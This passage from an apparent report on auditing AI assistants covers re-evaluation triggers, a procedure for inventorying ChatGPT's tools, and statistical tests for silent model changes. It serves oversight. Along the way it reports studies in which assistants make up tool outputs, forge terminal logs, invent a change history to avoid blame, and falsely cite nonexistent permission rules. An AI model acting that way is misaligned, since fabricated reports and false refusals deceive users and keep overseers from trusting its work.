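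A provider has to test the assistant to learn whether a full evaluation is required, which is somewhat circular. A short screening test could solve this. For the new shell, the provider might repeat the dangerous tasks that the model had failed for lack of software, along with a sample of requests the assistant should refuse. It would begin the full evaluation, with outside experts, only if the results had changed by more than the set amount.

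### Objections to mandatory triggers

The work involved is a weak objection to requiring a log entry of a sentence or two, but a much stronger one to requiring re-evaluations, which take up the time of the same specialists who work on making models safer. Providers can reduce this burden by testing a model with powerful tools before its launch and stating which later additions the results cover. Abraham and Bucknall point to aviation, medicines and medical devices, where manufacturers already have to disclose changes and sometimes test again. They don't claim that AI carries the same risks. The comparison shows that such rules can work in technically advanced industries, but not that the benefit would justify the burden for AI.

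Trivial notices are a more serious problem for the component trigger, which has no minimum size, so a provider would have to log even a corrected typo in a system prompt. With seven kinds of component and many experiments running at once, a large provider might produce thousands of entries a year. Regulators could reduce the number by requiring entries only for changes that let the assistant do something new, reach something new or escape an existing check. But the provider would again decide what matters, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. It might be better to require a complete log that auditors can search with software, plus a short public list of new abilities.

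A provider that knows which benchmark questions and prompts determine whether it must re-evaluate can also keep those results steady while the assistant changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but accept that neither would remove the problem. The component trigger is harder to game this way, since a provider can't hide a new shell by tuning the model's answers. It can still fail to report the shell, so outsiders need ways to check the log. They also face a legal difficulty, because many providers' terms restrict independent testing.

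Abraham and Bucknall do not discuss urgent security fixes. If someone finds that data can leak from an assistant's container, as Check Point did with ChatGPT, the provider needs to fix the flaw at once, and a public notice beforehand would tell attackers where to look. A logged disclosure need not delay the fix, because the provider can report it afterwards, within the allowed period, and withhold the technical details until every server has been fixed.

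The capability trigger is harder to apply in an emergency. A stricter filter might change the assistant's refusals by more than the threshold, so the provider would have to do a full re-evaluation. If the provider had to finish it before deploying the filter, users would remain exposed for weeks. The rule could let providers deploy an emergency fix immediately and evaluate it afterwards if the fix only removes access or adds a check. Adding a shell would not qualify because it gives the assistant more access, and a provider can usually postpone a new feature without putting anyone at risk.

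## How can a user find out what an assistant can do today?

No rule now in force clearly requires a provider to publish a current list of its assistant's tools, so anyone who needs one has to compile it. One person can do most of this with an ordinary account and a small web server. The procedure below builds on Willison's tests of ChatGPT in January 2026 and adds steps that make the results easier to repeat.

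1. Record the date, account type, region and selected model.
2. Ask the assistant for its tools in several new conversations, and compare the lists.
3. Have it use each ability on a harmless task whose result nobody could guess.
4. Open the activity trace and check what ran.
5. Have it fetch a file from your own server, and read the server's log.
6. Repeat the tests on other accounts.
7. Save an inventory of tools, languages and packages, and compare it with the previous one.
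8. Look for each ability in the provider's documents, including older copies.

A user can take all of these steps without sharing private data or trying to get around a restriction. An account with no mailbox or cloud drive connected is safest, though some tools may appear only after the user connects one.

### Recording the conditions

Two accounts can offer different models on the same day. OpenAI's *Catatan rilis* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its release notes, describes the launch of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Where subscribers could use the model depended on their plan, region and workspace settings. Some Plus and Pro subscribers would find Terra among the default choices in ChatGPT Work, while others would find GPT-6.1 Sol. Ordinary chat did not offer Terra. Two people with the same subscription could therefore run the same test in ChatGPT Work and get results from different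 models.

The record should also include which part of the product was used, the reasoning level and any security settings. Lockdown Mode, for example, restricts file downloads, so a user who forgot turning it on might conclude that ChatGPT can't download anything. A user can still record the wrong model, because ChatGPT may switch to a smaller one when they reach a usage limit, so it is best to run the tests well below that limit.

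### Asking the assistant for its tools

Willison asked ChatGPT to list its tools and give each one's signature, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts. Asking this precisely helps because the model can copy the answer from the tool descriptions in its context, which it can't do for most questions about its own nature.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models answer those harder questions. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour averaged 0.04, close to no relationship. It rose to 0.16 when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. The models seemed to rely on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. An assistant asked "Can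 you run Rust programs?" may give a similarly general answer if no tool description mentions Rust.

Models can reproduce their instructions fairly well. *Just Ask* (2026) compared the system prompt that Grok 4.1 Fast reported with the one xAI had published and found a similarity in meaning of 0.89. But there are few direct measurements of how accurately consumer assistants list their tools. The closest evidence concerns tools that models invent while trying to do a task.

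In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, then gave them to models that had no tools. The models invented a tool in 4.1% of cases (Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off) to 96.3% (a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1). In all four paired comparisons, the model or setting with more reasoning invented tools more often. These were small open models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial assistants.

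*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models, including stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 prompts each that were designed to cause mistakes. The models made three calls to nonexistent tools when the interface restricted them to a fixed list, and 34 when they wrote their requests as free text. When an assistant lists its tools in a chat, it is also writing free text, and no software checks the names. But Iyer's prompts were meant to mislead, so an honest request for a list should lead to fewer invented tools.

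Omissions are harder to catch. ChatGPT's list of tools in January included a function called "api_tool.list_resources", which finds further tools, so the list may have left out tools that the model had to look up first. A provider can also tell the model not to mention a tool.

Asking an assistant to list its tools in several new conversations helps catch random omissions. If a model randomly left a tool out of one list in five, the chance that three lists would all omit it would be 1 in 125. Repetition does not help if the omissions have a common cause, such as an instruction from the provider, so the auditor should also try some tasks that no listed tool appears to allow.

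Even an accurate description can mislead users. The January list included Rust among the document types for the canvas panel, so ChatGPT could write a Rust program there, but it could not run one.

### Tasks with results nobody can guess

A model's description of a tool is a reason to test it, but an easy test can falsely appear to succeed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined chats from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had no tools. Users seemed to expect web access in 221 conversations and code execution in 84. The assistant explicitly stated a limitation in about 25% of the first group and 36% of the second. These percentages are approximate because they come from a simple text search.

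In other conversations the assistant made up results. One user asked it to choose a chess move with a random-number function, and it replied that the function had returned 3. When the user pressed it, it admitted that its numbers were hypothetical. Another user asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389. The assistant displayed a program and its supposed output, which included two numbers not on the user's list.

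The assistant could also get a simple program's output right without running it, especially if the program resembled a textbook exercise, so the auditor needs a task that only a working tool can complete.

An auditor can use a *hash function* to test whether an assistant can run code. A hash function turns any text or file into a short string of characters, and a tiny change in the input gives a completely different string. The auditor generates a random string, computes its hash with a standard function called SHA-256, and asks the assistant for the same hash, which is practically impossible to guess. A strong reasoning model might conceivably work out one hash step by step, so it is safer to ask for 100,000 rounds, each applied to the previous result. An ordinary computer can do this almost instantly, but a model could not write out that much arithmetic.

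| Ability | Harmless test | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run code | Hash a random string 100,000 times | Which tool or language did the work |
| Run another language | Repeat the hash with a program in that language | Whether the assistant used Python instead |
| Install a package | Confirm that an obscure package is missing, install it, then hash one of its files with a random string added | Whether other packages install |
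| Download a file | Hash a new random file from the auditor's server | Whether downloads from other sites work |
| Return a file | Put the random string in a zip file and open it on another computer | Whether larger files or other formats work |

The instructions have to be exact, because a stray line break or a different way of feeding one result into the next round changes the hash. An auditor who gets a mismatch should check for these errors before deciding that the assistant made up its answer.

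#### When a test fails

A correct result shows that the ability worked on that account at that time. A failure has more possible causes. ChatGPT used to refuse shell commands seemingly at random, although they worked in other conversations. A tool may also be temporarily broken, and the model may not report this correctly.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with tool results it could not use, such as a garbled bank balance. When instructed to base its answer on what the tool returned, the model misled the user in 14.1% of cases. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blanked out the requested value.

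Most of the misleading answers presented an invented or garbled value as real. A few were false denials of an ability the model had, such as "I am not able to access account balances." These denials made up about 1.7% of answers with neutral instructions and less than 0.2% with the instructions to rely on the tool. They matter for an inventory because they make a broken tool look like a missing one. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an assistant gets an empty result and attributes it to a nonexistent privacy or permission rule.

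Clear error messages are useful evidence. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents (AI systems that use tools to do tasks) that accepted faulty data after at most one retry made up an answer in 27.8% of runs. After a plain refusal of permission, the rate was 11% to 15%. An auditor should look for the original error message in the trace and repeat a failed test on another day.

Asking the assistant to state whether the tool worked before it answers may also help. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" first, misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. They put the sentence in the model's standing instructions, so it may work less well in a user's message.

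A user still needs to test the assistant even if it says it expects to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success.

### Reading the activity trace

A correct hash shows that some program ran, and the activity trace can show which one. In ChatGPT, this is the Activity panel.

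Text in an assistant's answer is not a trace, even if it looks like a terminal window, because the assistant can make it up. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which classifies reported failures of coding assistants, includes 53 incidents of forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. In one, an assistant invented a history of code changes to avoid blame for an error.

The harness, the software that runs a model's tool requests, sometimes contributes to false reports of tool use. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 13 agents using simulated tools such as calendars and weather services. Depending on the model, agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. This happened mainly because a model could write a tool request and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness then accepted the answer without running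 the tool.

People could not reliably detect this from the answers. Three reviewers judged 100 of the runs, with only a description of each task to compare the answers with. In eight of the runs that Gurram could check, at least two of them marked an answer as correct although the agent had used no tool.

ChatGPT's panel mixes command logs with short summaries of the model's reasoning. Only the logs are good evidence that a command ran, and the panel may be incomplete. The January list included two Python tools, one of them for internal reasoning and described as "not shown to you", so an empty panel does not prove that no code ran. Auditors should save screenshots of the panel rather than rely on ChatGPT's shared transcripts.

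### Fetching a file from the auditor's own server

The provider controls both the tools and the trace, so at least one test should leave evidence on a machine the provider doesn't control. The auditor can put a few megabytes of random data at a new, unguessable web address and ask the assistant to download the file and return its hash. No search engine will have a copy. If nobody else knows the address, any request for it almost certainly comes from that conversation.

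The server's log records when the request arrived, the sender's network address, and the "user agent", a line of text that identifies the program making the request. According to OpenAI, the user agent contains "ChatGPT-User/1.0" when ChatGPT visits a page at a user's request. OpenAI also publishes a list of the network addresses these visits come from. Any program can send the same text, so the address is better evidence that a visit came from ChatGPT. The list may change, so an auditor should save a copy on the day of the test.

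OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a guide for businesses that receive requests from its products, explains that a listed IP address identifies OpenAI's network but not a particular user or workspace. The unguessable web address ties the request to one conversation. ChatGPT agent provides stronger proof of origin because it signs its web requests. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, a server's owner can check these signatures against a public directory of keys.

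The log can mislead in several ways:

- If the server is behind a relay such as Cloudflare, an ordinary log may show only the relay's address. Willison found the original address in a separate line that Cloudflare had added to the request.
- A relay or hosting company may block automated visitors, in which case the test fails even though the assistant tried to fetch the file.
- The name "OAI-SearchBot" belongs to OpenAI's search crawler, so a request under that name is not evidence of a download for a user.
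- ChatGPT may have to open the address with its web tool before it downloads the file, which leaves two entries for one download.

Unlike a log entry alone, a correct hash shows that the file reached the container, because the model could not copy several megabytes of random data from one tool to another as text. To take an inventory, the user does not need to know which of the provider's machines made the request.

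### Other accounts and staged rollouts

Suppose a provider has begun a staged rollout by giving a feature to a share *p* of accounts, chosen at random and independently of each other. The chance that one account lacks it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* accounts all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one account with the feature, that second number must be no more than 0.05:

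*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of accounts with the feature | Chance that a single account lacks it | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

For small shares, 3 divided by *p* gives nearly the same answer.

A feature's absence from one account is only weak evidence that the provider hasn't released it to others. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a provider has released a feature to 10% of accounts or to none. One unsuccessful test lowers the estimated chance of a release only from 50% to about 47%. After 29 unsuccessful tests on separate accounts, it is below 5%.

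A small team can rule out only large rollouts. If five accounts all lack a feature, the team can be 95% confident that the feature has reached no more than about 45% of accounts. With ten accounts, the limit is about 26%.

These figures hold only if the test always works on an account that has the feature. If the assistant refuses or makes a mistake half the time, a 10% rollout looks like a 5% one, and the auditor needs 59 accounts instead of 29. Repeating the test in new conversations on each account reduces this problem but can't replace additional accounts.

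The assumption that accounts receive a feature independently of one another often fails. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Global Rollout of ChatGPT Group Chat Feature* reports that OpenAI began testing group chats on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. An auditor with 299 German accounts would not have found the feature, even if every account in those four places had it. A week later OpenAI began extending the feature to logged-in users worldwide. In November 2026 OpenAI gradually introduced its payment feature for dots, and only for American Pro subscribers aged 18 or older with an eligible American card.

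Accounts in the same company can also share settings, so testing 30 colleagues' accounts may reveal little more than testing one. Spreading the tests across countries, plans and organisations is better. The formula then applies to each group separately, so a 95% chance of finding a rollout that reaches 10% of a group requires testing 29 of its accounts.

Opening hundreds of accounts may break a provider's terms, so it is better to recruit volunteers who already have accounts. A user can make a quick comparison in OpenAI's mobile apps, which in October 2026 began letting users stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own memory, settings and subscription. Two accounts on one phone will usually share a region, though, and are not an independent sample.

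A single verified success is much more informative than a failure because it proves that at least one account has the feature. It does not show how many other accounts have it, which is why Willison's repeat tests on a free account were useful.

### Saving and comparing inventories

An inventory should contain the test conditions, the full tool descriptions, the languages and packages with their version numbers, the network settings and the result of each test. The assistant can produce the software lists with commands such as "pip list", and the auditor can check in the trace that these commands ran. The assistant can also return whole folders as zip files, as ChatGPT did with its skills folder in December 2025.

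Tool names alone are not enough to detect a change in what an assistant can do. In January, ChatGPT listed its access to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts as read-only. If OpenAI later let ChatGPT send email, the tool group might still be called "gmail", and only its functions and the read-only label would change. Network settings can include passwords, which the auditor should remove before sharing the file. In the settings Willison published, the passwords were masked with asterisks.

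A file-comparison program can then list every difference between two inventories. Most will be routine, such as a newer version of a package. A new tool, a new language, a changed network setting or a missing "read-only" label deserves its own test. The auditor can first compare two inventories taken on the same day to learn how much containers normally vary.

An assistant may have changed even if two inventories are identical. The provider could add packages to its internal collection without changing the container, or it could replace the model. Detecting changes in the model takes repeated measurements and statistical tests.

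### Checking the official documents

The final step is to search the provider's documents for each ability that passed its test. The provider may not use the tool's internal name, so the search should include ordinary words such as "install" and "download". The English originals are the safest to use because some translations are made by AI. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise at Edu* (2026), a Filipino edition of its release notes for organisations, carries a notice saying so.

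Three copies of OpenAI's article on compliance logs show how archived versions can reveal changes in access. In a 2025 copy, *Compliance API for Enterprise Customers*, only Enterprise customers could get the logs, and they had to sign in to read the technical documentation. By mid-2026, OpenAI had also given Edu customers access to the logs, but customers still had to sign in to read the documentation. The later version, *Compliance API documentation*, refers to a public technical reference.

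The mid-2026 copy has no calendar date, only "Updated: 23 days ago", which is of little use unless the reader knows when someone saved the copy. Archived copies can also only show that the provider made a change at some point between two of them. If no version mentions an ability, the auditor should record its absence and the date of the search.

### What administrators can see

An organisation's administrators have information that ordinary users lack. In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, they can review which models members may use and which roles give them access, and they can control what connected apps can do. In June 2026 OpenAI added actions to its Slack connection that let ChatGPT join a channel, create a reminder, upload a file or update a user's profile. Administrators can see these actions and choose which to allow, while a member might learn only that an action failed.

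Administrators can also obtain logs. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI added records of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use, as described in its *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. The logs are available within minutes, and nobody can edit them. The current system also covers conversations and apps. Only a workspace owner can grant access to the conversation messages, which include chats that members have locked with a PIN.

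These records can improve the inventory procedure because a large organisation can search the activity of thousands of people for the first use of an unfamiliar app or Codex tool, which a small audit team would have to find by experiment. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring for these records, says they cover the tool calls Codex makes and the queries ChatGPT sends to connected apps. They do not cover products the organisation's own programmers build on OpenAI's developer service.

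Administrators still can't see everything OpenAI changes. The audit log records changes to Codex policies made through the workspace's settings, but OpenAI does not mention any record of changes it makes on its own servers. It also doesn't say whether the conversation logs include the commands ChatGPT runs in its container. An administrator could therefore have a complete record of the organisation's settings and still miss an upgrade like the one Willison found.

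OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for only 30 days. An organisation that wants to find out when its staff first used a new ability must download the logs continuously, starting before anyone suspects a change.

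## How can outsiders detect that the model or its settings have changed?

Auditors check whether a provider has replaced the model behind an assistant, or changed how long it reasons, by giving it the same prompts at two different times. They then work out whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Researchers have made tests for changes to a model or its settings cheap enough to run every hour on *endpoints*, the addresses at which providers serve models to other software. Consumer assistants, where providers add tools such as ChatGPT's package installer, are much harder to test this way.

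### Why one different answer proves little

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The provider's software turns the scores into probabilities and then picks a token. A setting called *temperature* controls how much the picks vary. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of picking that token is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

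At a temperature of 1, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability. Developers can set the temperature on many endpoints.

The answers can vary even at temperature zero, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also reach different machines. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of its possible replies fluctuated around a steady average.

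A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Researchers often summarise its accuracy with a number called the AUC, which is the chance that the test gives a higher score to a comparison in which the model has changed than to one in which it has not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

Measuring the AUC requires models with known changes. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models by training them on a few more examples, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. They call this collection TinyChange.

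### Repeated benchmarks

The most obvious method is to give the model the same test repeatedly. This requires only the model's text answers, and a falling score is easy to interpret. But the cost adds up. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues tried a cheaper version with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. They asked each question ten times before a possible change and ten times after, then averaged the size of the change in each question's share of correct answers. This can reveal a change that leaves the total score the same. For example, if a model goes from nine correct answers to five on one question and from five to nine on another, its total stays at 14, but its score on each question has changed by four.

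The method reached an AUC of 0.878 on TinyChange. Asking every question once an hour would cost $332 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

### Model Equality Testing

An auditor can also compare the texts themselves, without checking whether they are correct. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this as follows:

1. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. These can be one endpoint on two dates, or an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model.
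2. For each pair of answers, the auditor counts the positions at which the characters or tokens differ. This count is the Hamming distance. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" differ in one word out of three.
3. The auditor compares the distances between answers from the same source with the distances between answers from different sources.
4. If answers from different sources are further apart than chance would explain, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

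Step 3 compares the two samples using the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two models are identical, this value is zero apart from random variation.

Counting differences position by position can miss a change in how words combine if each word stays as common as before at each position. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the measure works well with small samples. They found that the measure could detect common alterations such as fine-tuning and quantization.

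On TinyChange, Model Equality Testing did worse than the algebra questions, with an AUC of 0.670 at a cost of $146 a year. This result used 25 prompts with 50-token answers at a temperature of 1, and the settings matter a great deal. In a later study by some of the same researchers, a version at a temperature of 0 reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. The researchers who ran both comparisons were promoting their own methods, so someone trying to get the best out of Model Equality Testing might do better still.

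### Log probability tracking

Some endpoints return more than text. For each token they can list the likeliest alternatives with their *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave them. One reply then reveals several precise numbers instead of a single word. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a test that needs only one token of output:

1. The auditor sends the prompt "x" *N* times, requests one token each time, and records the listed log probabilities. Endpoints return between 5 and 20 of them.
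2. Later, the auditor sends the same prompt another *N* times.
3. A token may appear in some lists and not in others. The auditor fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that list, since the missing token's value cannot be higher.
4. For every token, the auditor calculates its average log probability in the earlier and the later batch.
5. The test statistic *S* is the average absolute difference between these averages.

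If *m* tokens appear in total, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*, then

*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their averages were −0.50 and −1.20 in the earlier batch and −0.58 and −1.04 in the later one. The differences are 0.08 and 0.16, so *S* is 0.12.

Whether 0.12 is large depends on how much the endpoint's replies normally vary. The auditor can check this with a *permutation test*, which pools all 2*N* replies, splits them at random into two groups of *N*, recalculates *S*, and repeats this many times. If the endpoint has not changed, the original *S*, which compares earlier replies with later ones, is unlikely to exceed nearly all of the values from random splits. The *p*-value is the share of random splits in which *S* is at least as large as the original. If 3 out of 1,000 splits reach 0.12, the *p*-value is 0.003, and the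 auditor has good reason to think that the endpoint has changed.

With ten replies in each batch, the method reached an AUC of 0.915 on TinyChange. It could detect the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while Model Equality Testing did equally well only when half the weights were removed. Hourly readings cost 14 cents a year. The method was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and alters the model much less than ordinary training does.

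The main obstacle is access. Of 710 endpoints that replied on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also block requests for short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not from those reached through OpenAI's own service.

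### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone with a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, for the highest score.

Near-ties are so useful because dividing scores by a low temperature magnifies small differences between them. Suppose tokens A and B have the same score, and a small update to the model raises A's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need roughly 300,000 samples to detect this reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update raises A's probability from 50% to 99.995%, so B almost never appears and a few samples are enough.

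Most prompts have no such tie. If A leads B by 2 before the update and by 2.01 afterwards, the model will give A every time at a low temperature, and the auditor will see no change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of a small change's signal to the sampling noise falls to zero if one token leads, but grows without limit for almost every kind of small change if several tokens tie.

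Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but they are common in practice. Computers round the scores, and the small fluctuations on the servers can put either token ahead. An auditor can find border inputs without knowing anything about the model:

1. Send a large number of random one-token prompts, each three times, at temperature zero.
2. Keep the prompts that produced more than one first token.
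3. Send each of these prompts 50 times and record which tokens appear. This is the reference sample.
4. Later, send the same prompts a few more times and compare the results with the reference sample.

Searching for border inputs takes fewer than 1,500 requests at most endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues surveyed 131 endpoints and found at least one border input at 78% of them. They chose cheap endpoints, so the share may differ for the most expensive models. The search failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token the model wrote.

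On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, using five border inputs with three new samples each achieved an AUC of 0.90 for detecting changes and cost $2.20 a year. The AUC was 0.87 even when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

| Method | What the endpoint must return | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
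| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are not quite comparable, because the $2.20 for border inputs covers a complete test every hour, while the figures for the other methods cover only one answer to each prompt every hour. A complete test with those methods needs ten answers per prompt. With log probabilities, running one every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the real difference between the two cheapest methods is small.

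### The arithmetic of false alarms

An auditor who tests frequently needs a very low false-alarm rate. For one border input with two equally likely tokens, both of which appear in the reference sample, the simplest rule is to raise the alarm if either token is missing from the new sample.

If the model has not changed, each new sample is equally likely to give A or B, independently of the others. The chance that *n* samples all give A is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that they all give B is the same, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

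| New samples per check | Chance of a false alarm | False alarms a year with hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 2,190 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 548 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 17 |
| 15 | 0.006% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.02 |

An auditor who ran this check every hour would get about 17 false alarms a year from 8,760 checks, even though ten samples seem plenty for a single check. Checking 53 endpoints this way would produce about 900 false alarms a year.

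The auditor can use fewer samples by taking ten each time instead of 20 and repeating the check only after an alarm. Two false alarms in a row would then occur about once in 30 years. A real change that leaves only one token would set off both alarms, so requiring the second check barely reduces sensitivity.

Using several border inputs also helps. With three samples per input, one input gives three identical tokens by chance a quarter of the time, but five independent inputs all do so only about once in 1,000 checks. This is partly why Chauvin and colleagues got good results from only three samples per input.

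### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

The same statistics can show whether a company serves the model it advertises. For models with public weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an endpoint with a copy the auditor runs locally. For each prompt, the auditor requests one answer from the endpoint and generates many from the local copy (typically 100, according to *DiFR* by Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The auditor then uses the local copy to score how predictable each answer is and ranks the answers by score. If the models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so if its answers cluster at one end across prompts, the models probably differ.

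The rank test works with ordinary prompts, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise it and send those requests to the genuine model. A prompt consisting of the single letter "x", sent every hour, is much easier to spot. But the rank test doesn't help with GPT or Claude models whose weights are secret.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that does not require access to the model's weights. It is designed for checking resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The auditor asks the model five questions, 50 times each, in which it must choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. The auditor then compares the pattern of answers with that of the official endpoint. In the four cases for which the paper gives prices, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The test clearly distinguished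 16 models from one another, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The test also reacted to changes in settings. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but added instructions or changed the temperature, the test often reported a mismatch. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit could be enough. The researchers note that a hidden tool could also cause a mismatch, and that the test can't distinguish this from a different model.

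### What auditors found on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues tracked log probabilities at 189 endpoints from ten providers, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They used this rule instead of the permutation test at an ordinary threshold because a 1% false alarm rate would have produced thousands of false alarms over about 375,000 endpoint-hours.

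They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. Fireworks had nine at its 14 endpoints, Chutes had 11 at its 71, xAI had one at its 14, and OpenAI had none at its 19. All but three of the changes involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

These are suspected changes because nobody outside the companies knows what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may be trivial or counted twice. At one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text. Two changes at free endpoints also appeared at the paid versions of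 the same models. But the strict threshold must also have hidden many small changes.

In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change only if the results stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition.

One of the eight changes has independent confirmation. On 29 January the host Together AI recorded in its public changelog that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. Two other changes involved a DeepSeek model at the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had replaced the same model on 23 January, so these hosts may have replaced it too, but that is a guess.

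The confirmed case shows that the method can find a real replacement, but a swap to an entirely different model is among the easiest changes to detect. Together AI had also published the change, so it was not a silent update. Outsiders don't know what caused the remaining changes or whether they mattered to users. A new graphics chip, a quantized model and a new system prompt can all trigger the same alarm.

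### Why these tests miss new tools

If OpenAI connected a new tool to ChatGPT alone, an auditor could check the company's developer endpoints every hour and correctly find no change.

Testing ChatGPT itself would be more informative. The provider places tool descriptions in the model's context, and even one added sentence can shift next-token probabilities, so a test as sensitive as log probability tracking would probably react to a new tool. But the chat window returns no log probabilities and doesn't let the auditor set the temperature. The auditor could still ask Miao and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, but would have to start 250 new conversations. The assistant's memory, the date in its instructions and a staged rollout could all affect the result.

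Statistical tests are more useful for deciding when to look for a change than for finding out what has changed. If a test raised an alarm, the auditor would still have to take a new inventory of the assistant's tools to learn what it could now do.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows how much a provider can change without affecting its endpoints. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. In early 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Fortune (2026) reported that some said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

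On 23 April, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company attributed the complaints to three changes in its products:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Effect | End of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Faster but less intelligent answers | 7 April |
| 26 March | It cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, and a bug repeated this at every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 10 April |
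| 16 April | It added an instruction to write shorter messages | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

Anthropic said that the API, its service for developers, was not affected. This makes sense, because all three changes altered what Claude Code sent to the model. The default effort level is a value in the request, the system prompt is text in the request, and the bug caused Claude Code to ask the server to discard earlier reasoning. An auditor who sent the same test prompt to the API in February and April would therefore have missed the changes. Willison (2026) concluded that the fault was in the harness, Claude Code, and not in the models.

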